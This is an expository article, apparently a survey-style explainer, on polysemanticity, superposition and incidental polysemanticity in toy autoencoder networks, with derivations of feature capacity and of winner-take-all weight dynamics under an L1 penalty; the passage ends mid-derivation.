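# Incidental polysemanticity in toy neural networks: causes, training choices and measures of entanglement

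## What do polysemanticity, superposition and entanglement mean?

In an artificial neural network, a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties of the input, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. The distinction matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by examining their internal parts. If every neuron were monosemantic, a researcher could list what a network represents by going through its neurons one at a time, but many are polysemantic. In 2017, Olah and colleagues published a well-known example, a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea of polysemanticity back to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on "multifaceted" neurons, and gives its usual name in neuroscience,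 mixed selectivity.

The standard explanation for polysemanticity is that a network with more properties to represent than neurons has to use some neurons for more than one property. Lecomte and colleagues proposed a second explanation in a preliminary research report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, and in a 2024 workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. They argued that polysemanticity can also arise by accident, through random starting weights and the course of training, even when a network has more than enough neurons to give each property its own. Most of the evidence on both explanations comes from toy models, which are networks small enough to inspect weight by weight.

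### Neurons, penalties and features

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, often adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. The most common one in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons that operate in parallel form a layer, and a layer between the input and the output is a hidden layer. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right ones.

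People who train neural networks often add a penalty to the loss to keep the weights or activations small. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of their absolute values, and an L2 penalty to the sum of their squares. L1 pushes every nonzero value towards zero with the same force regardless of its size, so many values end up at exactly zero. The push from L2 weakens as a value shrinks, which tends to leave many small values. Penalizing the weights, which is called weight decay when the penalty is L2, has different effects from penalizing the activations.

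"Feature" is harder to define. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but this would include "cat plus car", which looks more like a mixture of features. The second counts only properties that people can understand, which would exclude, for example, a chemical structure that a protein-folding network relies on but nobody yet understands. The third, which the paper tentatively adopts, counts any property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The paper acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular.

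Toy models avoid the problem because the experimenter picks the features, usually one for each input coordinate. Scherlis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* that if the coordinates also vary independently, one can confidently call a neuron polysemantic when it combines several of them, since nothing in the data ties them together. In real networks, an observer may miss what the combined features have in common, or may see a single meaning in a neuron that doesn't have one. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues of the inputs that most strongly activate a given direction in a network. Random directions gave coherent patterns about as often as trained neurons did.

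### Feature directions and the basic toy model

The activations of m hidden neurons make a list of m numbers, which is a point in an m-dimensional space. A feature direction is the list that appears when one feature alone is active at unit strength. In a linear representation these lists simply add up. If the features have values x₁, …, xₙ and directions W₁, …, Wₙ, the hidden activations are

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ.

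Whether two features interfere with each other depends on the dot product of their directions, Wᵢ·Wⱼ, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the dot product is zero, the directions are orthogonal (at right angles). An m-dimensional space can have at most m mutually orthogonal directions.

Most of the experiments in this area use the toy model of Elhage and colleagues or a close relative of it. Its input has n coordinates, each of them a feature. Every feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. With S near 1 the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, as a dog's head is absent from most patches of most photographs. A matrix W with m rows and n columns compresses the input into m hidden activations, h = Wx, and the columns of W are the feature directions. The same matrix, transposed, expands them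 again:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The network is an autoencoder, trained to reproduce its input x as its output x′. Its loss is the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. A typical small case has 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions. The task is deliberately trivial apart from the narrow hidden layer, because the experiment is only meant to show how the network arranges its features when it has fewer dimensions than features.

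Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write the output for one feature in a form that shows where errors come from:

x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ ).

The first term is the signal, the feature's own value times the squared length of its direction. The sum is the interference, which comes from other active features whose directions overlap with this one. If all directions have length 1 and all dot products are zero, the output copies the input exactly, with no bias needed. Negative interference on an inactive feature is harmless because the ReLU turns it into zero. When features tend to occur together, interference can even help. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on records of which words occur in passages of Wikipedia text, and the presence of "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas".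 The features in the original toy model are independent, so interference has no such benefit and is error.

### Two features, rotated by 45 degrees

Every neuron in a layer can be polysemantic even when the layer's features don't overlap. Shi and colleagues show this with two features and two neurons. Each feature starts with its own neuron, so the feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron's activation is then 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂ and the second's is 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂. Both neurons now respond to both features, so anyone inspecting them individually would call both polysemantic.

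Yet the two directions are still at right angles, because their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Adding the two activations and multiplying by 0.71 recovers x₁, and subtracting the first from the second and multiplying by 0.71 recovers x₂. The toy model's output does not change either, because it depends on W only through WᵀW. As Elhage and colleagues note, any rotation O cancels out there, since (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW.

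So in this model, whether a hidden unit is polysemantic depends on the choice of axes. Counting polysemantic neurons is meaningful only if the layer has a privileged basis, which means that its axes are special to the network. Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for this case. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which language models represent words, have no privileged basis, and neither does the hidden layer of the basic toy model. Neither the random starting weights nor the loss favours a particular angle, so the trained directions end up at an arbitrary one and nearly every hidden unit responds to nearly every feature. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, make the same point for layers with exactly as many neurons as features.

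An activation function on the hidden layer makes the choice of axes matter. Suppose the rotated code above passes through a ReLU. When only the second feature is active, the ReLU changes the hidden activations from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71). The decoder then returns 0.5 for both features instead of 0 and 1. The same ReLU leaves the unrotated code unchanged.

An L1 penalty on the hidden activations has a similar effect. When the first feature is active at unit strength, the absolute values of the activations sum to 1 in the unrotated code and 1.41 in the rotated one, so training favours the code with one neuron per feature. An L2 penalty favours neither code, because the squares sum to 1 in both. Lecomte and colleagues put an L1 penalty on the hidden activations of their own toy model partly for this reason. They explained to a commenter that without it the hidden space would be rotationally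 symmetric, and polysemanticity would have to be described in terms of angles between directions.

A privileged basis does not guarantee that features line up with neurons. It is only a minimal condition for asking whether they do.

### Superposition

Polysemanticity describes neurons. Superposition describes directions, and rotating them leaves it unchanged. Elhage and colleagues use the word for a network that represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues adopt a more exact definition, which they credit to Prieto and colleagues. Choose a set of features and a tolerance ε. The set is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

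1. Interference: the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
2. Recoverability: a single decoder, meaning a function from the hidden activations back to feature values, reaches R² ≥ 1 − ε for every feature in the set.

R² is 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's mean squared error to the feature's variance. It equals 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always outputs the feature's mean. The rotated code meets the second condition but not the first, so it is not in superposition, even though its neurons look mixed.

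The second condition is easiest to see with two features on one neuron. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and their weights are 1 and −1, so the activation is x₁ − x₂. A decoder can take the positive part as the first feature and the negative part as the second, and it fails only when both are active and cancel out. Shi and colleagues calculate R² = 1 − p/(1 − p) for each feature, which is about 0.95 for p = 0.05 and 0.99 for p = 0.01. If both weights are 1 instead, the overlap is just as large, but an activation of 1 could have come from either feature. No decoder gets above R² = 1/2, so this pair is not in superposition at any tolerance below 1/2.

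The decoder matters too. For the weights 1 and −1, the best linear decoder (one that only multiplies and adds, with no ReLU) reaches only R² = 1/2, no matter how rare the features are. Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear when a linear decoder is good enough and non-linear when, as here, it is not. A linear test can therefore miss a feature that the network stores.

Both papers set up the definition for a layer with fewer dimensions than features, but neither condition depends on that. Shi and colleagues say that a set no larger than m can satisfy it. Two features with opposite weights on one neuron would qualify even if a hundred other neurons were unused. This case passes Elhage and colleagues' formal test for superposition, that the matrix WᵀW has no inverse, but their verbal definition, more features than dimensions, excludes it. The discrepancy matters because Lecomte and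 colleagues study exactly this arrangement.

In the toy model, overlap between two directions always produces mixed neurons, because directions with a nonzero dot product must both have a nonzero weight on at least one neuron. Mixed neurons can also occur without overlap, as the rotated code shows. "Entanglement" is a loose word for either kind of sharing, so a report that some training method lowered entanglement is hard to interpret without knowing whether the experimenter counted mixed neurons or compared directions.

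### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers don't know the feature directions in a real network in advance. A popular way to estimate them is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the hidden activations of the first. The SAE converts each list of m activations into values for a much larger set of units. Most of these values are zero for any given input, often because of an L1 penalty on them. The SAE then reconstructs the original list as a weighted sum of directions, one for each active unit. The directions for all the units form the SAE's dictionary. Researchers hope that each unit corresponds to one feature, even when features share neurons in the original network.

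A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is easily confused with the toy model, which is also an autoencoder. The toy model compresses known features into a few dimensions, while an SAE is used to recover unknown features from a similar compression. This use assumes that features are linear, one-dimensional and sparse. Shi and colleagues warn that when those assumptions fail, an SAE can still produce a reconstruction, but its units may split one feature between them or vary between training runs. An entanglement measure computed from dictionary directions is therefore a proxy that depends on the SAE as well as the network.

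### Necessary and incidental polysemanticity

Polysemanticity is necessary when a layer has fewer neurons than features, because some neurons must then represent more than one feature. It is incidental when there are enough neurons for every feature (m ≥ n) but features still share them. Lecomte and colleagues argue that this happens because two features can by chance start with their largest weight on the same neuron, and training can then strengthen the overlap. They present the two explanations as compatible, so a single network could contain both kinds of polysemanticity. Bereska and Gavves list other possible causes, including plain rotation and redundancy that a network develops in response to noise during training. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

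The distinction matters to people who want to inspect networks because necessary and incidental sharing have different remedies. Elhage and colleagues hope that a complete list of a network's features would let researchers show, for example, that it will not deliberately deceive, and polysemantic neurons make such a list harder to produce. If the sharing is necessary, removing it requires making the network wider or giving up some features. Incidental sharing can be removed without doing either, because the network already has enough neurons, and widening the network is an inefficient way to remove it. Lecomte and colleagues estimate that it can persist until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features, so 1,000 features might need about a million neurons, whereas 1,000 neurons would be enough to end necessary sharing. They suggest changing the course of training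 instead. A remedy for one kind can also cause the other. Elhage and colleagues report that an L1 penalty on hidden activations easily removes superposition from their toy models but raises the loss. In Lecomte and colleagues' model, the same penalty pushes each feature onto a single neuron, and sometimes different features end up on the same one.

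## Why do small networks store more features than they have dimensions?

Features that share a dimension interfere with each other, which raises the loss. Leaving a feature out also raises the loss, because the network then gets that feature wrong whenever it is active. When features are rare, sharing dimensions (superposition) raises the loss less than leaving features out, because two rare features are hardly ever active together.

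### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues compare two ways to represent two independent features in a single hidden dimension, where each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The first stores x₁ exactly and always outputs 0 for x₂. This is wrong whenever x₂ is active, so the expected squared error is p. The second uses the weights 1 and −1 from the earlier example, so that h = x₁ − x₂, with ReLU(h) as the output for x₁ and ReLU(−h) for x₂. This is wrong only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². The network then outputs 0 for both features instead of 1, giving a squared error of 2. The expected error is therefore 2p², which is less than p whenever p < 1/2. For p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.05 if the network drops a feature and 0.005 if the features share the dimension.

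Shi and colleagues add that a network with a bias can drop a feature with less error by outputting the feature's mean instead of always outputting 0. This lowers the loss from dropping to p(1 − p), so sharing is better only when p < 1/3. But a bias also helps the shared code, because the network can then output a small positive value when h = 0, which reduces the error when both features are active. If both options use their best bias and weights, sharing is again better for every p below 1/2. In all these versions, the loss from dropping a feature shrinks roughly in proportion to p and the loss from sharing roughly in proportion to p², so sharing has a much lower loss when features are rare.

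Without the ReLU, the readout is linear, and sharing a dimension between two features doesn't reduce the total error. The limit of R² = 1/2 for linear readouts, mentioned earlier, is the squared correlation between x₁ and h. If V = p(1 − p) is the variance of each feature, the covariance of x₁ with h is V and the variance of h is 2V, which gives V²/(V × 2V) = 1/2 for every p. The two features together leave an error of V/2 + V/2 = V, the same as storing one and outputting the mean of the other.

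In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) extend the comparison to any number of dimensions. They start with a network that gives m features a dimension each and drops the rest, then add one more feature in the opposite direction to an existing one. The gain is of order p and the added interference is of order p², so a network without superposition is never optimal when features are rare, independent and equally important.

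### Benefit and interference in the loss

Elhage and colleagues describe the same trade-off for the toy model as a whole. If they remove the ReLU from the output, the loss is roughly

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum, the feature benefit, falls as the network represents more features at full length. The second sum is the interference, and it grows whenever two directions overlap. In this linear version, representing more than m features never pays.

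To see what the ReLU changes, they split the loss according to how many features are active. As S approaches 1, nearly every input has one active feature or none. When feature i alone is active, with value 1, the loss summed over all choices of i is

L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)².

Interference now adds error only if Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ is positive. Two directions more than 90 degrees apart don't interfere with each other on such inputs, even with no bias. A negative bias can also cancel a small positive overlap, but it lowers the output for the active feature as well.

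Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each pair has a dot product of −1/2, so when only one feature is active, the interference is negative, the ReLU removes it, and recovery is exact. But if all three are active at equal strength, their directions sum to zero. The hidden activations are then the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

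### Effects of sparsity and importance

Elhage and colleagues first trained the model on five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two antipodal pairs (pairs of exactly opposite directions). At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon. With 20 features in 5 dimensions, superposition began among the less important features and reached the most important ones only at higher sparsity. A model with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed essentially the same pattern.

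Many features change at once in these runs, so the researchers also isolated a single "extra" feature by training models with two features and one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, and the probability that a feature is active from 1 to 0.01. For each combination they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They also calculated the loss of three candidate solutions: store only the first feature, only the second, or both with opposite signs.

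In both the trained models and the calculation, the best solution changes abruptly. Each candidate's loss varies smoothly with sparsity and importance, but where two losses cross, a different candidate becomes the best and the second feature's weight jumps. Physicists call this a first-order phase change. Models with three features and two dimensions had similar boundaries. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) repeats the two-feature experiment, and its ordinary network also leaves out the second feature when sparsity is low.

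Tom McGrath found another possible outcome besides the three candidates, which he called a "confused feature" regime. In a comment published with the original paper, he calculated the exact loss for a version of the network without a bias. According to Shi and colleagues, this regime occurs when both features are important and often active. Both weights then settle near 1/√2 with the same sign, so the network outputs the average of the two features for each of them.

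### Feature capacity and regular shapes

Between dropping a feature and giving it a dimension there are many degrees of sharing. The usual measure is feature capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature receives:

Cᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

The sum includes j = i, so a feature orthogonal to all others has capacity 1. Each member of an antipodal pair has capacity 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and a feature whose weights are all zero is assigned capacity 0. The capacities of all features add up to at most m. Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity feature dimensionality.

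"Toy Models of Superposition" measured the average number of dimensions per represented feature in models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, trained at many levels of sparsity. As sparsity rose, this average stayed near 1/2 over a wide range instead of falling smoothly, because most features had formed antipodal pairs, in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension. The capacities of individual features clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular geometric shape.

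| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A layer with 30 dimensions holds many of these shapes in subspaces at right angles to each other, so features interfere only with others in the same shape. The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which is to find how electric charges that repel each other spread out on a sphere. This is because, with equal importance, no bias and a fixed number of unit-length directions, only the interference term of the loss can still change, and lowering it means pushing the directions apart.

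Elhage and colleagues suspect that this geometry is partly specific to their model, and *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* supports this. In that paper's toy model, which squares its hidden activations, all the features that share dimensions form one large, less regular group.

Capacity also ignores the sign of the dot products between features, because it squares them. Two features that share one neuron each have capacity 1/2 whether their weights are 1 and −1 or both 1, but a decoder can recover them accurately only in the first case. Capacity therefore measures how much of the space a feature gets, but not whether a decoder can recover it.

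Elhage and colleagues found that storing more features per dimension makes the network easier to attack. They tested it with adversarial examples, which are small changes to the input chosen to cause large errors, and limited each change to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training on such attacks reduced superposition, but removing it completely took changes as large as 80% of the input's length.

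### How a network divides its capacity

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis and colleagues explain why some features get a whole dimension while others share or get nothing. They treat capacity as a limited budget that the network divides among features. They assume that extra capacity for a feature never raises the loss and that each permitted division can be achieved by some weight matrix. When the loss is at its minimum, moving a little capacity from one feature to another cannot lower it. All features that share must therefore have the same marginal value, λ, which is the drop in loss from a little more capacity. A feature gets its own dimension if its marginal value exceeds λ even at capacity 1, and the network drops it if its marginal value is below λ even at capacity 0.

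Sharing also requires diminishing returns from capacity. If each increase in a feature's capacity makes the next increase more valuable, the benefit of moving capacity from one feature to another grows as more is moved, so every feature ends up with a capacity of 0 or 1.

To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network with m neurons that each square a weighted sum of the inputs. Its single output has to match Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the expected loss is

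L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

Here k is the kurtosis of the features, E[xᵢ⁴], which is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. Raising k puts more weight on representing features without changing the weight on interference.

When the kurtosis k is at most 3, the value for a normal distribution, the network gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and drops the rest. When k > 3, features with importance between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ share dimensions. A feature that is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes one of two opposite values equally often has a kurtosis of 1/p, so sharing becomes possible when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.05, the kurtosis is 20 and features with importance between about 0.11λ and λ share dimensions. A feature with importance 0.5λ then receives a capacity of about 0.44. The paper compares these predictions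 with trained networks of 3 neurons and 6 features and finds that they also describe networks with several other activation functions.

The argument identifies the best division of capacity, but training may not reach it. Elhage and colleagues had to train their smallest models many times and keep the best result, because gradient descent (the step-by-step method of training) rarely moves a network from one arrangement to another. The argument also explains sharing only when there are fewer dimensions than features (m < n). Otherwise, every feature can have capacity 1, so sharing needs a different explanation.

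### Correlated and unequally frequent features

The features so far have been independent, but Elhage and colleagues also trained models on features that were always active together and on features that were never active together. With two dimensions for four features in two correlated pairs, the model placed the features in each pair at right angles. It placed features that were never active together in opposite directions. This opposite placement lowers the loss because the ReLU removes the interference between the two features unless both are active.

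With three correlated pairs of features in only two dimensions, the network had no room to place the members of each pair at right angles, and it placed them side by side. When the features were also active more often, pairs began to merge, so that the network stored only the sum of the two features and lost the difference between them. One pair had merged once features were active on roughly 5 to 15% of inputs, and all three had merged above roughly 25%. In a larger model with 10 dimensions and two sets of 10 correlated features, features were nearly orthogonal to others in their own set and overlapped with features in the other set. Which unrelated features share a neuron may therefore depend on how often they occur together in the data.

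Frequency has a similar effect on a single feature. The researchers started with five features arranged in a regular pentagon, each active on 5% of inputs, and made one of them rarer. The others moved towards it and took up some of its space. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the other four features formed two antipodal pairs and the network stopped representing the rare one.

### From shared directions to shared neurons

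The basic toy model has no privileged basis, so its results are about directions. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained models with 10 features of decreasing importance and 5 neurons. For each setting they show, they trained 1,000 models and kept the one with the lowest loss.

Increasing sparsity turned monosemantic neurons into polysemantic ones. When features were active on at least half of the inputs, all five neurons were monosemantic. When they were active on 20% to 50%, the three most important features each had their own neuron and the next three shared the other two. At 5% to 8%, every neuron was polysemantic, and at 4% or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons.

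The researchers acknowledge that this experiment has a weakness, because reproducing the input doesn't require a ReLU in the hidden layer. If the hidden neurons have biases, training makes the biases positive and keeps the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. The researchers therefore also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which ordinarily takes two ReLU neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). These networks also put features in superposition, so features can share neurons in computation as well as in storage.

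### What a small training set changes

All of these models were trained on fresh random data throughout. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same toy model on fixed sets of T examples. They gave the model two hidden dimensions and 10,000 input features, each active on 0.1% of inputs, and scaled every input to length 1.

With few training examples, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the hidden activations of the examples formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example. The network had memorised the examples by storing them in superposition. With a large training set, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. At intermediate sizes, neither the feature directions nor the activations formed a clear shape, and the loss on new data rose before it fell again,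 which is called double descent.

Two outside researchers repeated the work, and their results appear with the paper. Marius Hobbhahn found double descent with fewer and less sparse features and with other loss functions. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but at different training set sizes. His models began to store features at about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original, and he could not find the reason. This threshold moved when he changed the sparsity but not when he changed the weight decay. Models with very different sparsities switched to storing features once the training set contained each feature roughly 10 times, although the pattern was less clean with more hidden dimensions.

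When Jermyn put one example into a set of 30,000 five times, that example took the place of one of the five features in the pentagon. A feature-by-feature count of sharing in a network trained on little data may therefore partly measure memorisation. A network that looks very entangled by that count can have a simple structure when described in terms of its training examples.

### When a network represents a feature at all

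The pentagon that leaves out 9,995 features raises the question of how wide a layer must be before it represents all of them. Guo and colleagues answered it for large versions of the toy model, with 10,000 equally important features and, in the main experiment, an average of Ē = 50 active at once. They counted represented features with the formula

r = (Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖⁴,

which gives the number of nonzero directions if these all have the same length.

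In narrow layers, the networks represented some features with directions of substantial length and dropped the others, whose directions had lengths close to zero. All features had the same importance and frequency, so nothing in the data distinguished the dropped features from the rest. As the researchers widened the layer, the networks represented more features, until they represented all of them. Even in narrow layers, the number of represented features, r, was larger than the number of dimensions, m, so the networks used superposition both before and after the layer was wide enough to represent every feature.

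A simple comparison explains where the transition lies. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width. Representing it exposes it to interference from the other active features, and this falls as the layer gets wider. The two costs are of similar size at a critical width that grows like

m* ~ Ē log(n/Ē),

up to a constant factor. For Ē = 50 and n = 10,000 the formula gives about 265, or some 38 features per dimension. Below the critical width, dropped features account for most of the loss, which grows in proportion to Ē and changes slowly with width. Well above it, interference dominates. The loss then grows roughly with the square of Ē and falls in proportion to 1/m. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) had already reported the 1/m rule for strong superposition, in a toy model and in language models, and had found that the loss in weak superposition depends on the active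 features that the model has not learned.

Guo and colleagues call the transition continuous because the fraction of features represented reaches 1 without a jump. This is compatible with the abrupt changes in the two-feature experiment, because each feature still has either a substantial direction or almost none, while the number of features in each group changes gradually.

When some features are more frequent than others, the network represents the frequent ones first and gives them more space. Representing every feature then takes a wider layer, although the loss is lower. The theory behind these results treats interference as random Gaussian noise. It matched the trained models closely when all features were equally frequent, but the basic version wrongly predicted that uneven frequencies would leave the loss in wide layers unchanged. The experiments covered only moderate unevenness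 and simple forms of correlation, and it remains open whether the results hold for other architectures.

Sharing dimensions may also speed up training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, compared networks that compressed 1,024 features through a fixed random matrix with networks that had a separate dimension for each feature. The uncompressed networks learned features one after another, starting with the most frequent, while the compressed ones learned them in parallel. In one setting, the loss fell with training time t like t^−0.09 without compression, according to the theory, and like t^−1 with it. But the compressed networks also had a bias and a ReLU that the others lacked. And since the compression was fixed in advance, the speed-up can't explain why a network would adopt superposition during training.

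Too little training can make features appear to be in superposition even when the network has enough dimensions to give each its own. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a new version of the sparsity experiments, with 20 hidden dimensions and three runs per setting. In the first attempt with 20 features, about 8% of features appeared to be in superposition at 95% sparsity and 82% at 99%. This happened because the number of training steps was enough for common features but too few for rare ones. Very sparse features appear in few batches of data, so their weights take longer to settle. Researchers therefore need to rule out undertraining before they report that features share dimensions in a network with enough for all of them.

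## How can one neuron end up with two features when neurons are plentiful?

A layer with at least as many neurons as features can give each feature its own neuron, but two unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes, can still share one. *Incidental polysemanticity* (Victor Lecomte, Kushal Thaman and two co-authors, posted 15 November 2023) attributes this sharing to collisions, in which both features happen to have their largest weight on the same neuron. The workshop version, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, also names neural noise as a cause.

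### A model with one active feature at a time

Lecomte and colleagues used a variant of the toy autoencoder described earlier. It has n features and m hidden neurons, with m ≥ n, and no biases. As before, one matrix W does both the encoding and the decoding, but here it has one row per feature, so row Wᵢ is the feature direction and the output is

x′ = ReLU(WWᵀx).

The training data consist of n inputs. In each input, one feature is 1 and the others are 0, so two features are never active together. A commenter on the post questioned this simplification.

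The main addition is an L1 penalty of strength λ on the hidden activations. When feature i is active, the hidden activations are the entries of Wᵢ, so in this model penalizing the activations is the same as putting an L1 penalty on the weights. The two penalties would differ if some features were more frequent than others or if several could be active at once.

Added up over the n inputs, the loss is

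L = Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ ],

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of the direction and ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The first term is the error on the active feature, the second is the error on the inactive ones, and the third is the penalty. Perfect reconstruction requires every direction to have length 1 and no two directions to have a positive dot product.

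With two features and two neurons, one way to meet these conditions is W₁ = (1, 0) and W₂ = (0, 1), which gives each feature its own neuron. Another is W₁ = (1, 0) and W₂ = (−1, 0), which puts both on the first neuron and leaves the second unused. The output ReLU separates the opposite signs, so reconstruction is perfect in both cases, and the penalty is 2λ in both. (Strictly, the penalty makes the best length slightly less than 1, but by the same amount in the two solutions.)

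A neuron can hold at most two features in this way, because a third would have the same sign as one of the others. A layer of m neurons therefore has 2m places, one for each combination of neuron and sign. Any arrangement that puts the n features in different places achieves the minimum loss. Sharing lowered the loss in the models of the previous section, but here it makes no difference, so the number of shared neurons depends entirely on which of these arrangements training reaches.

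Two of the model's simplifications probably matter little. Lecomte and colleagues argue that separate encoder and decoder weights would reinforce each other during training and end up almost identical, provided they started small or training included some weight decay. If the features were orthogonal directions in the input instead of single coordinates, a fixed linear transformation of the encoder would give back the same training process.

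### The forces on a feature direction

Training moves each direction against the gradient of the loss:

dWᵢ/dt = 4(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢ − 4 Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)Wⱼ − λ sign(Wᵢ).

Here t is training time, roughly the number of training steps. The first term, the feature benefit, lengthens Wᵢ until its length reaches 1. The second, interference, pushes Wᵢ away from every direction less than 90 degrees from it. Other directions have no effect because the ReLU sets their contribution to zero. The third, regularisation, pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same strength. *Incidental polysemanticity* drops the factors of 4, as do the formulas below, which only rescales λ and the unit of time.

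The starting weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of order 1/√m, so each direction starts with a length of order 1. The penalty must be small enough not to remove all the weights immediately.

### How one weight wins

Suppose first that there is no interference, so that each feature direction develops on its own. The size of a single nonzero weight then changes at the rate

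d|Wᵢₖ|/dt = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|Wᵢₖ| − λ.

The feature benefit is proportional to the weight, but the penalty is the same for all weights. The two balance at the threshold

θ = λ / (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²).

Weights larger than θ grow and smaller ones shrink. The difference between any two nonzero weights of the same direction grows at a rate of (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) times its current size, because the penalty cancels out. Training therefore never changes the order of the weights, so the one that starts largest stays largest. Once a weight reaches zero, it stays there because its feature benefit is then also zero.

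The threshold itself moves. The length of the direction soon settles at a value just below 1, where the feature benefit makes up for what the penalty removes. Setting the rate of change of ‖Wᵢ‖² to zero gives

1 − ‖Wᵢ‖² ≈ λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ / ‖Wᵢ‖²,

and putting this into the formula for the threshold gives

θ ≈ ‖Wᵢ‖² / ‖Wᵢ‖₁.

The threshold is an average of the weights' sizes in which larger weights count for more. If a direction has three weights left, of sizes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.98/1.6, or about 0.61. The largest weight grows and the other two shrink. Once the smallest is gone, the threshold rises because it averages only the two larger weights. As long as the remaining weights are unequal, at least one is below the threshold. The process ends when one weight is left, because its size then equals the threshold.

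This is a winner-take-all process, and the winner's initial advantage is small. Among 256 normally distributed weights, the largest is typically only about 10% larger than the next. The choice of neuron for each feature is therefore close to random, and the starting weights determine it before the network has seen any data.

### How long it takes

Lecomte and colleagues estimate the time by tracking the sum of the weights' absolute values, ‖Wᵢ‖₁. If m′ nonzero weights of similar size remain and the direction has length 1, each weight has an absolute value of about 1/√m′, and the sum is about √m′. The square of the sum is therefore roughly the number of remaining weights.

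The sum changes at the rate (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)‖Wᵢ‖₁ − λm′. With the length close to 1, this becomes

d‖Wᵢ‖₁/dt ≈ −λv‖Wᵢ‖₁²,

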